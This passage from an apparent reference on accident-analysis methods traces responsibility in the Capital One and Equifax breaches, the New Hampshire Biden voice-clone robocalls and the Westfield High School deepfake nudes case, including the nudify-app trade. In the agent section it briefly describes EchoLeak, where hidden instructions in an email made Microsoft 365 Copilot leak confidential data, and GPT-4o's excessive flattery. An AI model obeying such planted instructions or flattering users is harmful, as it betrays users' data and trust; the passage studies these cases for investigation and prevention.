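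*A Case Study of the Capital One Data Breach* (Novaes Neto, Madnick and colleagues) reconstructs the attack with the help of the FBI's complaint. It matches each step of the attack to controls in a standard security framework, rather than using CAST, and lists 61 controls, counting repeats, that could have helped. The bank was responsible for putting all of these in place. The complaint was useful because it described the attacker's commands, which the FBI had found in a file on GitHub. The bank confirmed from its own logs that the commands had run. The file and the logs would have been just as informative if nobody had traced them to the attacker, Thompson.

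Khan, Kabanov and colleagues (2023) offer a closer comparison with Equifax in *A Systematic Analysis of the Capital One Data Breach*. According to a summary by the software vendor Doppler, *Understanding cybersecurity at multiple levels* (2025), they used the same kill chain and set aside its first two phases, reconnaissance and weaponization, as beyond the bank's control. They did this even though the attacker's name had been public for years. They found that a server had far more permissions than it needed, and that the head of information security had no direct channel to the board. Similarly, Equifax's head of security often wasn't invited to senior leadership meetings, and TJX had nobody in charge of cyber security across the company.

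The studies support the conclusion that the attacker's identity makes no difference to the causes an analyst finds, but less strongly than they seem to. Madnick is an author of all of them, and he and Kabanov used the TJX breach to interpret the Equifax breach, so the similar findings are not independent. Madnick also starts from the premise that an attack can succeed only if a control was defective or missing and someone higher up overlooked the gap. An analyst who accepts this premise will find a failure by the defenders in every breach, whoever the attacker was.

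The arrest did help the analysis. Thompson had once worked for Amazon, which hosted the bank's data, so an analyst had to consider whether she had used inside access. If she had, a better firewall might have made no difference. Doppler reports that the vulnerability had been publicly documented for years, so she would not have needed inside knowledge. An analyst needs to know what kind of attacker was involved, and a name sometimes helps to establish that.

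The arrest also linked the breach to others. Novaes Neto and colleagues report that prosecutors accused Thompson of stealing data from more than 30 other organisations, and that she had built a tool to find cloud servers with misconfigured firewalls. If that many customers make similar mistakes, the service may make the mistake too easy. Amazon told KrebsOnSecurity (2019) that the cause was a misconfigured firewall and not its own services, but in November 2019 it released a new version of the service through which the attacker had obtained her credentials, with extra protections. In this case, knowing who the attacker was gave analysts a reason to look at an upstream company.

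### Treating the office picture as a breach

Suppose an analyst applied the Equifax method directly to the faked picture in the office chat. The employer would be the defending organisation. The man in accounts would find his colleague's portrait on the staff page (reconnaissance), use the app to produce the fake (weaponization) and post it (delivery). The analyst might recommend taking portraits off the public website and appointing a moderator for the chat.

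The analyst would recommend nothing for the weaponization phase. Kabanov and Madnick mark this phase "not applicable" in the Equifax study because it takes place outside the company's systems, where the company's safety constraints can't prevent it. In the office case, however, the phase involves the app, the model, the web host and the payment company, which are most of the upstream actors. Kabanov and Madnick leave a similar gap in the Equifax study. They mention the code that somebody published on GitHub, but don't examine whether that person or GitHub could have acted differently.

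The omission is reasonable for Equifax, because it could have protected itself by installing an update. The woman in the picture could have done little to protect herself short of keeping every photograph of herself off the internet, and an analysis that treats her side as the defence could easily end up blaming her.

The analyst can solve this by redrawing the system boundary around the whole supply of undressing apps. The man in accounts is then the disturbance, and the host, the app store and the payment company are controllers that should have been ready for someone like him.

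But moving the boundary also removes the evidence that made the breach studies possible. Equifax was a known company with auditors, a board and annual reports, and state laws required it to tell people about the breach. More than 60 government investigations followed, and it agreed to pay at least $575 million. The operator of a nudify app may be known only through its website. Even among breaches, good evidence is unusual. Novaes Neto and colleagues chose Capital One partly because so much about it was public, and describe it as a "rare exception". The published studies therefore show how well the method works when good evidence is available.

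### Controllers who want the harm

A more basic problem is that CAST assumes that controllers share a safety goal. Salim and Madnick define a controller's goal as the safety constraints it must enforce. Most remedies from a CAST analysis, such as better feedback or clearer authority, help only if the controller wants to prevent the harm, or at least has something to lose from it.

The breach studies suggest that the method can work even when security is only weakly shared as a goal. The 2021 article on Equifax recommends making security a "shared goal" throughout an organisation, which it was not at Equifax. Managers had deliberately left the breached system out of the card security checks, and Indiana's lawsuit alleged that the company's compliance reports were false and misleading. The method could still handle this case because Equifax was responsible for the data and wanted to avoid its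 theft, even though security was a low priority. The breach cost the company more than $1.2 billion.

The operator of a nudify app, by contrast, sells the harm, so these remedies won't work. Madnick's idea of semiconscious decisions doesn't apply either, because the operator knows what the app is for.

The Equifax method also relies on a clear distinction between the attacker outside the system and the defenders inside it. The app's operator fits both roles, because it is responsible for the missing safeguard and also supplies the tool the attacker uses. It is probably best to count the operator as part of the disturbance.

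The analyst has to judge what a hidden party wanted, because the right recommendation depends on it. If a general image app lacks a consent check, its operator may just have been careless, and the analyst can recommend adding one. If the app is a nudify app, the analyst should instead recommend cutting off its hosting and payments. The analyst can tell these cases apart without the operator's name, because advertising an app as a way to undress people makes its purpose clear. It is harder to judge the intent of someone who retrains a public model to produce nude images and uploads it without comment. That person may have had consenting adults in mind, or may not have cared whether the people depicted consented.

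Like the banks in the Equifax case, payment companies fall somewhere in between, because they earn fees from the sellers they are supposed to check. When the analyst can't tell from the evidence whether a company acted in good faith, they can look for a remedy that works either way, such as tests of what the seller actually offers by someone the seller doesn't pay.

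## What evidence can reach an upstream actor

The Equifax analysts could explain so much because government investigators had made the company hand over its records. The office's IT staff has no power to demand records. How far an analyst can trace their colleague's fake picture depends on which records exist, who holds them, and who can demand them.

### Who holds what

| Evidence | Actors it can lead to | Who holds it | Who can get it |
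|---|---|---|---|
| System logs | User, deployer, model maker | Whoever runs the system | The company itself; police, regulators or litigants with legal authority |
| Model and version identifiers | Model maker, anyone who retrained the model | The app's operator | The same |
| Provenance marks | The maker of the tool | Anyone with an intact copy of the file | Anyone who can read the mark, which may require the toolmaker's help |
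| Hosting records | The app's operator | The web host | Police, regulators, litigants |
| Payment records | The app's operator, the paying user | The payment company and both parties | The same, or either party voluntarily |
| Platform account data | Whoever posted the picture | The platform | Police, regulators, litigants |
| Court disclosure | Anyone a court can order to answer | The parties to the case | The parties; the public sees only what they file openly |

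In general, police can seek warrants, regulators can demand records from the firms they regulate, and someone who sues can ask the court to order disclosure. American courts sometimes let a victim sue an unnamed "John Doe" and then demand the name from a company that has it. Journalists and academics have none of these powers, which differ between countries and are harder to use across borders.

Provenance marks are the only evidence in the table that comes with the picture. Some tools attach signed data identifying the software that made a file, and others hide a watermark in the image. Either could identify the app to someone who knew nothing else about it. But a screenshot loses the attached data, and the operator of a nudify app has little reason to add a mark.

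### The New Hampshire robocalls

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of residents received a recorded call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, urging them to "save" their vote for November. The caller ID showed the number of a former state Democratic Party chair who was running a write-in campaign for Biden. The former chair got a call from a confused recipient at about 6:17 that evening and complained to the attorney general's office the next morning.

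The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (2024), published on 22 January, identifies no suspect, software or phone company. By then officials had the message, the date and the false caller number, and they thought the voice was artificial. The department asked recipients to email it the time, origin and content of their calls.

Investigators could work from the voice or from the phone calls. Balasubramaniyan, who runs the voice-fraud detection company Pindrop, analysed the audio in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* (2024), published on 25 January, and concluded that it was made with software from ElevenLabs, which sells voice-cloning tools. A day later, Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Bans Account Blamed for Biden Audio Deepfakes* (2024) quoted an unnamed source who said that ElevenLabs had traced the recording to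 a user and suspended the account. If so, ElevenLabs had found the account within five days of the calls. The public learned who the user was four weeks later, when he told NBC News himself.

The phone calls took longer to trace but led to more actors. Two call-monitoring services, YouMail and Nomorobo, helped the state to identify specific calls. The state then asked the Industry Traceback Group, the phone industry body officially designated for such work, to trace them. Each company in the chain identified the one before it:

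1. Lingo Telecom, the carrier that had put many of the calls onto the public phone network, identified its customer as Life Corporation, a Texas company.
2. Life identified Voice Broadcasting, a company under the same ownership, which had used Life's equipment to send the calls.
3. Life also identified Voice Broadcasting's client, a political consultant called Steve Kramer.

These steps come from the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) in which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, fined Kramer $6 million. The FCC had the traceback results by 31 January, and Life's answers to its subpoena are dated 7 February, 17 days after the calls. The man who made the recording said Kramer had told him that nobody could trace the calls because the number was false.

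That man, a magician from New Orleans, went public on 23 February, and Kramer admitted his own part within three days. In March both produced records in response to subpoenas, including Kramer's email with the script and the magician's reply with two versions of the recording.

On 6 February, the day before Life's answers, the attorney general's office announced that it had identified "the source" of the calls as Life and an individual named Walter Monk. The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024) adds that the office was still investigating whether Life had worked with or for anyone else. An analyst who read only the main finding would have put an intermediary at the start of the chain. The office also had only Nomorobo's estimate of 5,000 to 25,000 calls, whereas Life's records showed 9,581.

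### Records that mislead

The magician received $150 for the recording through the payment app Venmo. The money came from Kramer's father, who, according to Kramer, kept track of such payments for him. A payment record identifies the account holder, who may not be the person who ordered the work, so an investigator with only this record would have identified Kramer's father instead of Kramer.

The calls also carried something similar to a provenance mark. For internet-based calls, American carriers must attach a signed statement of how much they know about the caller. The highest level, A, means that the carrier knows its customer and has verified the customer's connection with the number displayed. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) states that Lingo gave an A to all 3,978 of the calls it reported carrying. Lingo relied on a one-page form from 2021 in which Life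 had promised to check its customers' numbers. The false mark made other carriers less likely to block the calls or flag them as suspicious. A toolmaker's mark on an image could be equally misleading if nobody checks what it certifies.

Lingo first told the FCC that a switch had signed the calls "inadvertently". Five weeks later it said that its policy allowed A-level attestation for customers who had signed a form. The FCC considered it unclear which explanation was right, even though Lingo was a known company answering a subpoena. The answer determines whether the remedy is to repair a switch or replace a policy.

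The companies' counts don't agree either. Shortly before the FCC published its notice, Lingo raised its figure to 13,235 calls, more than Life had reported for all carriers combined. The FCC had no time to check the new figure.

### What an analyst could have inferred on the first day

Suppose an analyst had listed the necessary roles on 22 January, knowing only what the attorney general's office had announced.

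| Role | Could an analyst have inferred it? | Who filled it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the script and order the calls | Yes | Kramer | Emails, his own interview |
| Make the recording | Yes, but not that this was a separate person | The magician | His own account, emails |
| Supply the voice-cloning software | Yes, if the voice was artificial | ElevenLabs | Audio analysis, the magician's account |
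| Send the calls | Yes, but not that two companies shared the role | Voice Broadcasting and Life | Life's subpoena response |
| Put the calls onto the phone network | Yes, but not how many carriers did so | Lingo and other carriers | Traceback, call records |
| Pay for the recording | Only as a possibility | Kramer's father | Payment record |
| Make the borrowed phone number available | Probably, since campaign treasurers appear in public filings | The Federal Election Commission's website | Kramer's interview |

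The analyst would have identified the roles well but poorly estimated how many actors filled each one. This is the weakness of FRAM described earlier, where one hexagon can stand for several companies. The comparison also favors the analyst, because listing the roles is easier when one already knows the answer.

Voice Broadcasting was the most important omission. It took Kramer's instructions, including which number to display. With his permission, it also added a sentence telling people to call that number to stop further calls. It was therefore better placed than Life or Lingo to ask why a consultant wanted to use somebody else's number. Kramer has said that the company he used didn't know what he was doing.

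Outsiders with lawyers also seem to have missed Voice Broadcasting. The League of Women Voters, a voting rights group, and three people who had received the calls sued over them. The League's *Complaint* (2024), from March, names Kramer, Lingo and Life as defendants. Voice Broadcasting appears only in the League's *First Amended Complaint* (2024), although the FCC had known of its role since early February. Voice Broadcasting was an unsuspected actor to anyone without access to Life's answers.

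Lingo carried 3,978 of the 9,581 calls in the FCC's account, so more than 5,600 must have entered the network some other way. The FCC names no other carrier in its description of how it traced the calls.

The evidence about ElevenLabs is also thin. The FCC states that the magician used the company's software, citing Pindrop's analysis and NBC's report but no records from ElevenLabs. The two sources agree, so the finding is probably right. Although almost everyone involved was eventually named, neither source shows what safeguards ElevenLabs had against cloning a president's voice, or why they didn't stop this recording.

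### What the courts added

The lawsuit produced limited evidence. The League settled with Lingo, Life and Voice Broadcasting. Kramer never responded, and the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) recommended a default judgment against him. In a default, the court treats the factual claims in the complaint as conceded, so nobody tests them at trial. The magistrate judge relied on the FCC's findings in assessing whether Kramer had acted knowingly, so an analyst who counted the court and the FCC as independent sources on that point would be counting the same evidence twice.

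The suit produced some evidence of its own, a sworn declaration in which the magician recounted what Kramer had told him about tracing. The FCC then used the declaration.

Kramer's acquittal in the criminal case gives an analyst no reason to remove him from the diagram. In May 2024 the state charged him with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, and the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024) notes that its inquiry into other parties was continuing. A jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025, but *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports that he had admitted organising the calls. His defence was that the voter suppression law didn't apply to this primary and that the message hadn't impersonated a candidate.

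Identifying Kramer has not led to much payment. He told reporters that he would not pay the FCC's fine, and the Associated Press article *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls* quotes his reasons for also refusing to pay $22,500 to the three voters. His interview with investigators was more useful because it provided information that a phone company's records could not have shown. He explained that he had wanted a New Hampshire number because people there would be more likely to answer, and that he had found one in public campaign filings.

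### What investigators need from an AI agent

Someone requested the recording and a tool produced it. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser, can take many more steps between the request and the harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework for such cases, drawing on systems safety and the study of human error. The framework covers three kinds of cause, each with its own evidence.

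| Kind of cause | What it covers | Most specific evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding (code that connects the model to users and tools) | System prompts, scaffolding logs, technical documentation, records of changes |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information the agent encounters | User prompts, web pages or emails the agent read, details of its tools |
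| Cognitive errors | Failures in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | Reasoning traces, the agent's responses and actions, timestamps and other log data |

The evidence in the last row also bears on the first two kinds of cause. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive errors" to mean visible flaws in what the agent does, without assuming that it thinks like a person. They caution that a reasoning trace, the text a model produces while working through a task, doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

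A victim might see some of the agent's actions, but the developer or deployer holds most of this evidence. Ezell and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that security researchers found in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. It isn't clear from the public advisories whether Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for the user's request or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Microsoft was known to have built and run Copilot, so this gap in the evidence wasn't caused by an unidentified actor.

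Labels based on public information can hide gaps in the evidence. Annotators using such information attributed a Korean chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias". Ezell and colleagues observe that fuller records could give a more precise explanation, for example by showing whether the company's instructions to the people rating the chatbot's answers had produced the bias.

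Full access doesn't guarantee an explanation either. When an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering in April 2025, the company could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which seemed beneficial, had together caused the problem.

A complete log of what the model received is the most promising record for finding actors nobody suspects. If three companies had each added standing instructions to a chatbot, all three sets should appear in the log, even if none of the companies knew about the others. The analyst might not learn from it who wrote which instruction, but would learn that someone else had written some of them. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep such logs for every component, with timestamps and version identifiers, and give investigators fuller access than the public.

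Companies may delete relevant logs before an investigator asks for them. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI can arrange for the companies to keep nothing. The magician made his recording on 20 January and came forward on 23 February, by which time a 30-day log would have been deleted unless somebody had prevented it. New Hampshire sent document preservation notices to Life, Lingo and other entities on 6 February. An investigator who suspects a company's involvement should ask it to preserve its records before working out its exact role.

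The framework is a proposal, and its only worked case is a short discussion of EchoLeak. The framework also fits the office picture poorly, because the image generator did what the user wanted and so made no cognitive error. The useful categories would be system factors, such as the training data, but an operator nobody can find has the evidence for them.

### Reporting duties and who they bind

Some laws now require companies to report incidents without waiting for a subpoena. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires this of providers of high-risk AI systems. Sidhu and colleagues list its deadlines as 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious incidents, which include breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date. In November 2025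 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules on which the article depends, so that date needs checking against the amended text.

The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice to help companies follow them. The code's third draft, which Ezell and colleagues quote, would commit companies to reporting the chain of events behind a serious incident "as far as it is reconstructable", and a root-cause analysis. This is closer to a systemic account than most incident forms are, but Ezell and colleagues point out that the EU had not yet explained how to do the analysis or what evidence to use.

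California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same definition of an incident and sets a 72-hour deadline for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The robocalls would probably not have triggered any of these duties, even if every actor had been known. The American definition covers deaths and injuries from stolen models or loss of control, harm from catastrophic risks, and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways, so it does not include a fake phone call. In Europe, a general voice-cloning tool is probably not a high-risk system, regardless of what one customer does with it.

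If nobody can find the operator of a nudify app, nobody can enforce a reporting duty on it. The authorities then receive no report and may not learn of the incident. An analyst who treated official reports as a complete list of incidents would miss those with the best-hidden operators.

The New Hampshire case suggests a way round this, because the FCC could act before it knew who had ordered the calls. It regulates carriers, and on 6 February it told Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls. It also notified other carriers that they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo didn't deal with the problem within 48 hours. Lingo had already suspended service to Life after learning of the investigation. It later settled for $1 million and agreed to check its customers more thoroughly.

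There seems to be no equivalent of the Industry Traceback Group for faked pictures. A regulator could still require web hosts and payment companies to record their customers' identities and answer questions about them quickly. This duty would bind companies the regulator can find, but it would do nothing about someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) argues more broadly for collecting reports from several kinds of people. It cites a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, which estimated that 91% of collisions were reported to the US aviation regulator. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff filed 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. Reports about a nudify app could likewise come from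 victims, platforms, hosts and payment companies, each of which knows something the others don't.

Wei and Heim find that few reporting systems both help an industry learn and hold companies to account, because the prospect of a fine discourages voluntary reports. A payment company that discovers a nudify app among its customers may quietly close the account instead of reporting it, and the analyst would then lose the best lead to the operator.

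## One incident analysed both ways: faked nude images at a New Jersey school

The office picture is invented, but something very similar happened at Westfield High School in New Jersey in 2023. That case can show how much evidence a real incident leaves. The AIID records it as Incident 597 and links it to 57 news reports. When Richards and colleagues downloaded the database in March 2025, no incident had more than 58 reports, so an analyst is unlikely to find a school deepfake case with much more press coverage.

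### What happened at Westfield

Most of what the public knows about how the pictures were made comes from a lawsuit that one of the girls and her family filed in early 2024. *Teen Girls Confront an Epidemic of Deepfake Nudes in Schools* (Singer, 2024) reports their account. In the summer of 2023, a boy at the school asked the girl, who was 15, to accept him as a friend on Instagram, where her profile was private. Once she agreed, he copied photographs of her and several other girls, used an AI app to turn the photographs into fake nudes, and shared the fakes in a Snapchat group.

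The girls learned of the images only in October, by word of mouth. According to FOX 5 NY's *Westfield High School student accused of creating AI nude images of classmates*, one of the boys told one of the girls. A report in the AI Incident Database adds that boys had started acting "weird" and the school took four days to find out why.

Students told school staff about the images on Friday 20 October 2023, and the principal, Mary Asfendis, wrote to parents that afternoon. *Westfield High School Principal Addresses Parents After Word of Fake Photos* (2023), from the local news site TAPinto, quotes the letter. Asfendis believed that students had deleted the pictures and were no longer circulating them. She had told the police, offered counselling, and promised to contact the families involved before the weekend. In another report in the AI Incident Database, one mother recalled the principal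 telling her that four people had confirmed that pictures of her daughter had circulated.

That daughter seems to be Francesca Mani, then 14, who soon spoke publicly about the case alongside her mother, Dorota. Francesca told Singer that staff had taken some boys aside quietly but called the girls to the office by name over the intercom. Her mother said the school told her it had suspended the accused boy for one or two days. The district would not discuss discipline.

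The police investigation led to no charges. TAPinto's *Lawsuit Criticizes Lack of Charges in Westfield Fake Nude Pix Case* (2024) reports that the mayor and the police chief had explained in late 2023 that this was partly because school staff had interviewed students without a parent or lawyer present, and a court would not admit those interviews. According to the lawsuit, police told the girl's family on 24 January 2024 that they couldn't pursue charges at that time because they couldn't use what the school had learned, and the boy and other potential witnesses would not talk or give them access to their devices. The family complained that the police had therefore never found out how far the pictures had spread or made sure that everyone had deleted them. TAPinto could not reach the police for comment.

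At a school board meeting in late March 2024, Dorota Mani accused the district of trying to make the incident "vanish into thin air" and said parents had still not received an official report. The superintendent said the district was "establishing clear guidelines".

The Manis had more success with lawmakers. *In The World Of Deepfake Porn, Tech Moves Faster Than Law* (Rothauser, 2025) reports that when they confronted the school, they found no relevant law and no clear punishment. In 2025, New Jersey made it a crime to make or distribute such images, with a possible prison sentence and a fine of up to $30,000, according to a 2026 report by the radio station New Jersey 101.5. Francesca Mani also attended the signing of the federal Take It Down Act in 2025. None of the Westfield boys faced charges.

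### Twenty-four entries and two actors

By the spring of 2024, the public knew little about the tool. The girl's lawyers wrote that the boy had used an app "possibly" called ClothesOff. AIID editors now identify it as ClothOff, which they spell "Clothoff". The AI Incident Database's *Clothoff* page shows these entries for the incident in December 2026:

| Field | Entries |
|---|---|
| Alleged developer (4) | Developers of Clothoff; Deepfake technology developers; Synthetic image generation technology developers; Synthetic media generation technology developers |
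| Alleged deployer (6) | Unnamed male students at Westfield High School; Adolescent boys; Boys; Men and boys; Deepfake creators; Synthetic media creators |
| Alleged harmed parties (9) | Francesca Mani; Unnamed female students at Westfield High School; Adolescent girls; Girls; Women and girls; Victims of deepfake abuse; Educational communities; Privacy; Epistemic integrity |
| Implicated systems (5) | Clothoff; AI nudification tools; Deepfake technology; Synthetic image generation technology; Synthetic media generation technology |

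An older version of the record in the AI Incident Database had only five entries: the developers of Clothoff, the male students, the female students, Francesca Mani and Clothoff itself. Editors have since added 19 more entries without identifying another contributor. The new entries "Boys", "Adolescent boys" and "Men and boys" help researchers find the record, but all describe the same students.

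Snapchat and Instagram are missing from the Westfield entry, although both feature in the lawsuit. The AI Incident Database's *Synthetic image generation technology* page shows that editors listed both as implicated systems in a similar case at an Australian school. A researcher counting incidents involving Snapchat would therefore find the Australian case but miss Westfield.

The older version also shows part of the MIT classification. The risk domain is "Malicious Actors & Misuse", which is reasonable, but the subdomain is "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", which makes the case sound like a scam. The causal labels would presumably match those for Almendralejo: human, intentional and post-deployment.

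The OECD's categories are also easy to apply. OECD's *Italian Privacy Authority Blocks AI Deepfake App Clothoff* (2025) classifies ClothOff's activity as an incident rather than merely a hazard, because use of the AI system had directly caused harm, including privacy violations. Westfield is an incident for the same reason. None of these labels explains how a schoolboy could get such an app.

### The business behind the apps

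*The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) counts more than 200 nudify services that require no technical skill. Ding and colleagues cite an estimate from Indicator's audit of nudify sites that the trade is worth over $36 million. Most of the audited sites relied on large technology companies for hosting and sign-in.

A service like this also needs customers and a way to charge them. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* names Mastercard and Visa as companies that let sellers take payments, and reports that Google consistently listed deepfake tools at the top of its search results. Antipov (2026), in *30 000 реклам приложений для раздевания людей*, reports that the Tech Transparency Project had found 30,000 advertisements for undressing apps on Instagram, placed by a business partner of Meta, Instagram's owner. The campaign had run for months before anybody noticed it.

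Some operators hide what they sell. Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026) summarises a WIRED investigation into more than 400 connected apps and domains that posed as everyday services, such as language lessons and workout coaches. Each app contacted a server that selected either a harmless or an explicit version for that user. Users who came from an ad on Meta's platforms apparently got the explicit one. Apple removed 19 of the apps, and Meta said it had banned the operator in 2025.

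An app-store employee who downloaded one of these apps to check it might therefore have seen only a tool for turning pet photographs into portraits. In CAST's terms, the operator was giving the store a false process model. Testing what a seller actually offers is still a good remedy, but the tester has to reach it the way a customer would.

Less is known about the underlying models. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined fake nudes on the message board 4chan and found that the two main families of open models behind them lacked effective protections, and that sites hosting adapted models played an important part. But the people on 4chan are not the commercial operators, so an analyst can't assume that a paid app runs on the same models.

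None of this research is about Westfield, and most of it describes the trade a year or more after the incident. An analyst can learn from it which kinds of company to look for behind the boy's app, but not which companies were involved.

### An AcciMap of the Westfield case

One analyst made the AcciMap and CAST below as illustrations for this reference, using public sources on one case. Another analyst would draw some boxes differently and get different counts.

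Both analyses first use only what the public knew about the case by 8 April 2024, when Singer's article appeared, and later research on the trade and on state law. *Documented* means a source states the point about this case or about the law at the time, even if only as an allegation in court. *Inferred* means the point follows from the known facts or from research on similar apps. *Unknown* means no public source had answered the question. In the last column, "harm" means that fake pictures of the girls circulated and that some copies may still exist.

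| No. | Level | Factor | Evidence | Status | Leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Government | No state law was aimed at faked sexual images | New Jersey 101.5; Rothauser | Documented | No link established |
| 2 | Government | Few laws required companies to keep nudify apps off their services | Ding and colleagues on state laws | Inferred | 5 |
| 3 | Regulators | Whether any regulator had examined the app | None | Unknown | Not drawn |
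| 4 | Companies and local government | The app's operator had no effective check for consent | The boy got the pictures | Inferred | 13 |
| 5 | Companies and local government | Other companies hosted the app and provided sign-in | Indicator's audit of similar sites | Inferred | 13 |
| 6 | Companies and local government | How the boy found the app | None | Unknown | Not drawn |
| 7 | Companies and local government | Whether he paid, and through which company | None | Unknown | Not drawn |
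| 8 | Companies and local government | Whether Snapchat had received a complaint | None | Unknown | Not drawn |
| 9 | Companies and local government | The school district had no clear rule on AI-made images | Students and parents, in Singer | Documented | 11 |
| 10 | Technical and operational management | Which model the app used, and what safeguards it had | None | Unknown | Not drawn |
| 11 | Technical and operational management | School staff interviewed students without a parent or lawyer | Mayor and police chief, in TAPinto | Documented | 17 |
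| 12 | Actor activities | The boy got into a private account by a friend request | Lawsuit | Documented | 13 |
| 13 | Actor activities | He used an AI app to fake nude pictures | Lawsuit | Documented | 14 |
| 14 | Actor activities | He shared them in a Snapchat group | Lawsuit | Documented | Harm |
| 15 | Actor activities | Students who saw them did not tell an adult for weeks | Gap between summer and 20 October | Inferred | Harm |
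| 16 | Actor activities | The boy and potential witnesses withheld statements and devices | Police, quoted in the lawsuit | Documented | 17 |
| 17 | Actor activities | Police never established how far the pictures had spread | Lawsuit | Documented | Harm |
| 18 | Equipment and surroundings | The app needed no technical skill | *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* | Inferred | 13 |

Of the 18 boxes, 8 are documented, 5 inferred and 5 unknown. All eight documented factors concern the students, the school, the police or state law. None concerns the companies that supplied the app or carried the pictures, except that the boy shared them on Snapchat.

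The arrows have less support than the boxes. The sources directly support only 5 of the 12 arrows, those from factors 11, 12, 13, 14 and 16. The rest are judgements. For example, the arrow from factor 9 to factor 11 assumes that a clear rule would have told staff to call the parents before interviewing anyone, but a district could easily write a rule without that requirement.

Factor 1, the missing state law, belongs on the map but has no arrow because it isn't the obvious cause. Lawmakers made it their main concern, but the reasons the police gave the family were about evidence. Nobody knows whether a law would have deterred the boy, who may never have heard of it. Shane Vogt, a lawyer for the girl who sued, told Indicator that he had found viable claims under existing law, particularly federal law. He also said that officials in such cases had often responded that current laws didn't apply,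 so the lack of a state law may have affected how hard some of them tried.

Factor 12 names the boy's friend request, which is also a choice of wording. An analyst could have written "girls had recognisable photographs on Instagram", which is equally true. The natural recommendation would then be for girls to post less, which puts the burden on them. Naming the friend request leads to a recommendation about the boy's behaviour instead.

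Working through the factors that somebody could change produces seven measures:

- The state bans making and sharing such images.
- The state requires hosts and sign-in companies to keep nudify apps off their services.
- The district adopts a rule on AI-made sexual images.
- The school involves parents and police before interviewing anyone.
- The school gives students a private way to report such pictures.
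- The school teaches students, boys especially, what these pictures do to people.
- Police ask platforms on the first day to preserve their records.

Telling the app's operator to check for consent is not on the list, because in April 2024 nobody knew whom to tell.

### A CAST of the same case

In the CAST, the loss is the damage to the girls' privacy, dignity and sense of safety. Two hazards led to it. Teenagers could use an app that makes fake nudes of people without their consent, and copies of the pictures could stay on phones that nobody was able to check. The constraints are that nobody should be able to get a fake nude of a real person without that person's consent, and that once a victim reports one, somebody must be able to find and delete the copies.

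The responsibilities below are all inferred from those constraints. The other entries carry their own marks.

| Controller | Responsibility | Missing control | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| State lawmakers | Forbid the pictures | No law aimed at them (documented) | Whether anyone had warned lawmakers (unknown) |
| App's operator | Refuse to undress people who have not consented | No effective check (inferred) | Whether victims could complain to it (unknown) |
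| Web host and sign-in company | Refuse to serve the app | They served it (inferred) | Whether anyone had told them what it did (unknown) |
| Advertising, search and app-store companies | Keep the app away from teenagers | Whether any of them led the boy to it (unknown) | Whether they knew what it did (unknown) |
| Payment company | Refuse the seller | Whether it handled a payment (unknown) | Whether it knew what it was paid for (unknown) |
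| Model maker | Make the model hard to misuse | Which safeguards it had (unknown) | Whether it could see the misuse (unknown) |
| Snapchat | Stop users from sharing the pictures | Nothing stopped the boy from sharing them (documented) | Whether anyone complained (unknown) |
| School | Protect students and help police to act | No clear rule, and interviews the police could not use (documented) | Staff heard nothing until October (documented) |
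| Police | Find the copies and have them deleted | No access to devices (documented) | No usable statements (documented) |

Of the table's 18 entries on missing control and feedback, 6 are documented, 2 are inferred and 10 are unknown. The feedback column is especially incomplete because only the entries for the school and the police could be filled in.

The most useful finding is that the school collected information in a way that kept the police from using it. Staff learned a good deal within hours, and if the mother's account is right, four people had confirmed that the pictures had circulated. But the police, who had the authority to investigate a crime, could not use the students' answers.

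No public source explains why the staff acted as they did, but Asfendis's letter suggests a sympathetic reason. It was a Friday, students were worried that there might be pictures of them, and she had promised to contact the families before the weekend. Questioning students at once was the quickest way to find out who was pictured. Knowing that the criminal case later collapsed makes it too easy to call this a blunder.

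Other schools also struggled with how to involve the police. A detective asked an assistant principal at a high school in Issaquah, near Seattle, why the school had not reported a similar case. Singer reports that the assistant principal asked what she was supposed to report. A middle school in Beverly Hills contacted the police after learning of a case in February 2024, and two weeks later the school board approved the expulsion of five students. These cases make it less likely that Westfield's trouble was specific to one principal, though they don't show what happened there.

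The CAST suggests five measures:

- Schools and police agree beforehand who interviews students and who asks for devices.
- Schools give students a private way to report such pictures.
- A victim's single complaint goes to the platform, the host and the payment company together.
- A regulator tests suspicious apps as a customer would and tells those companies what it finds.
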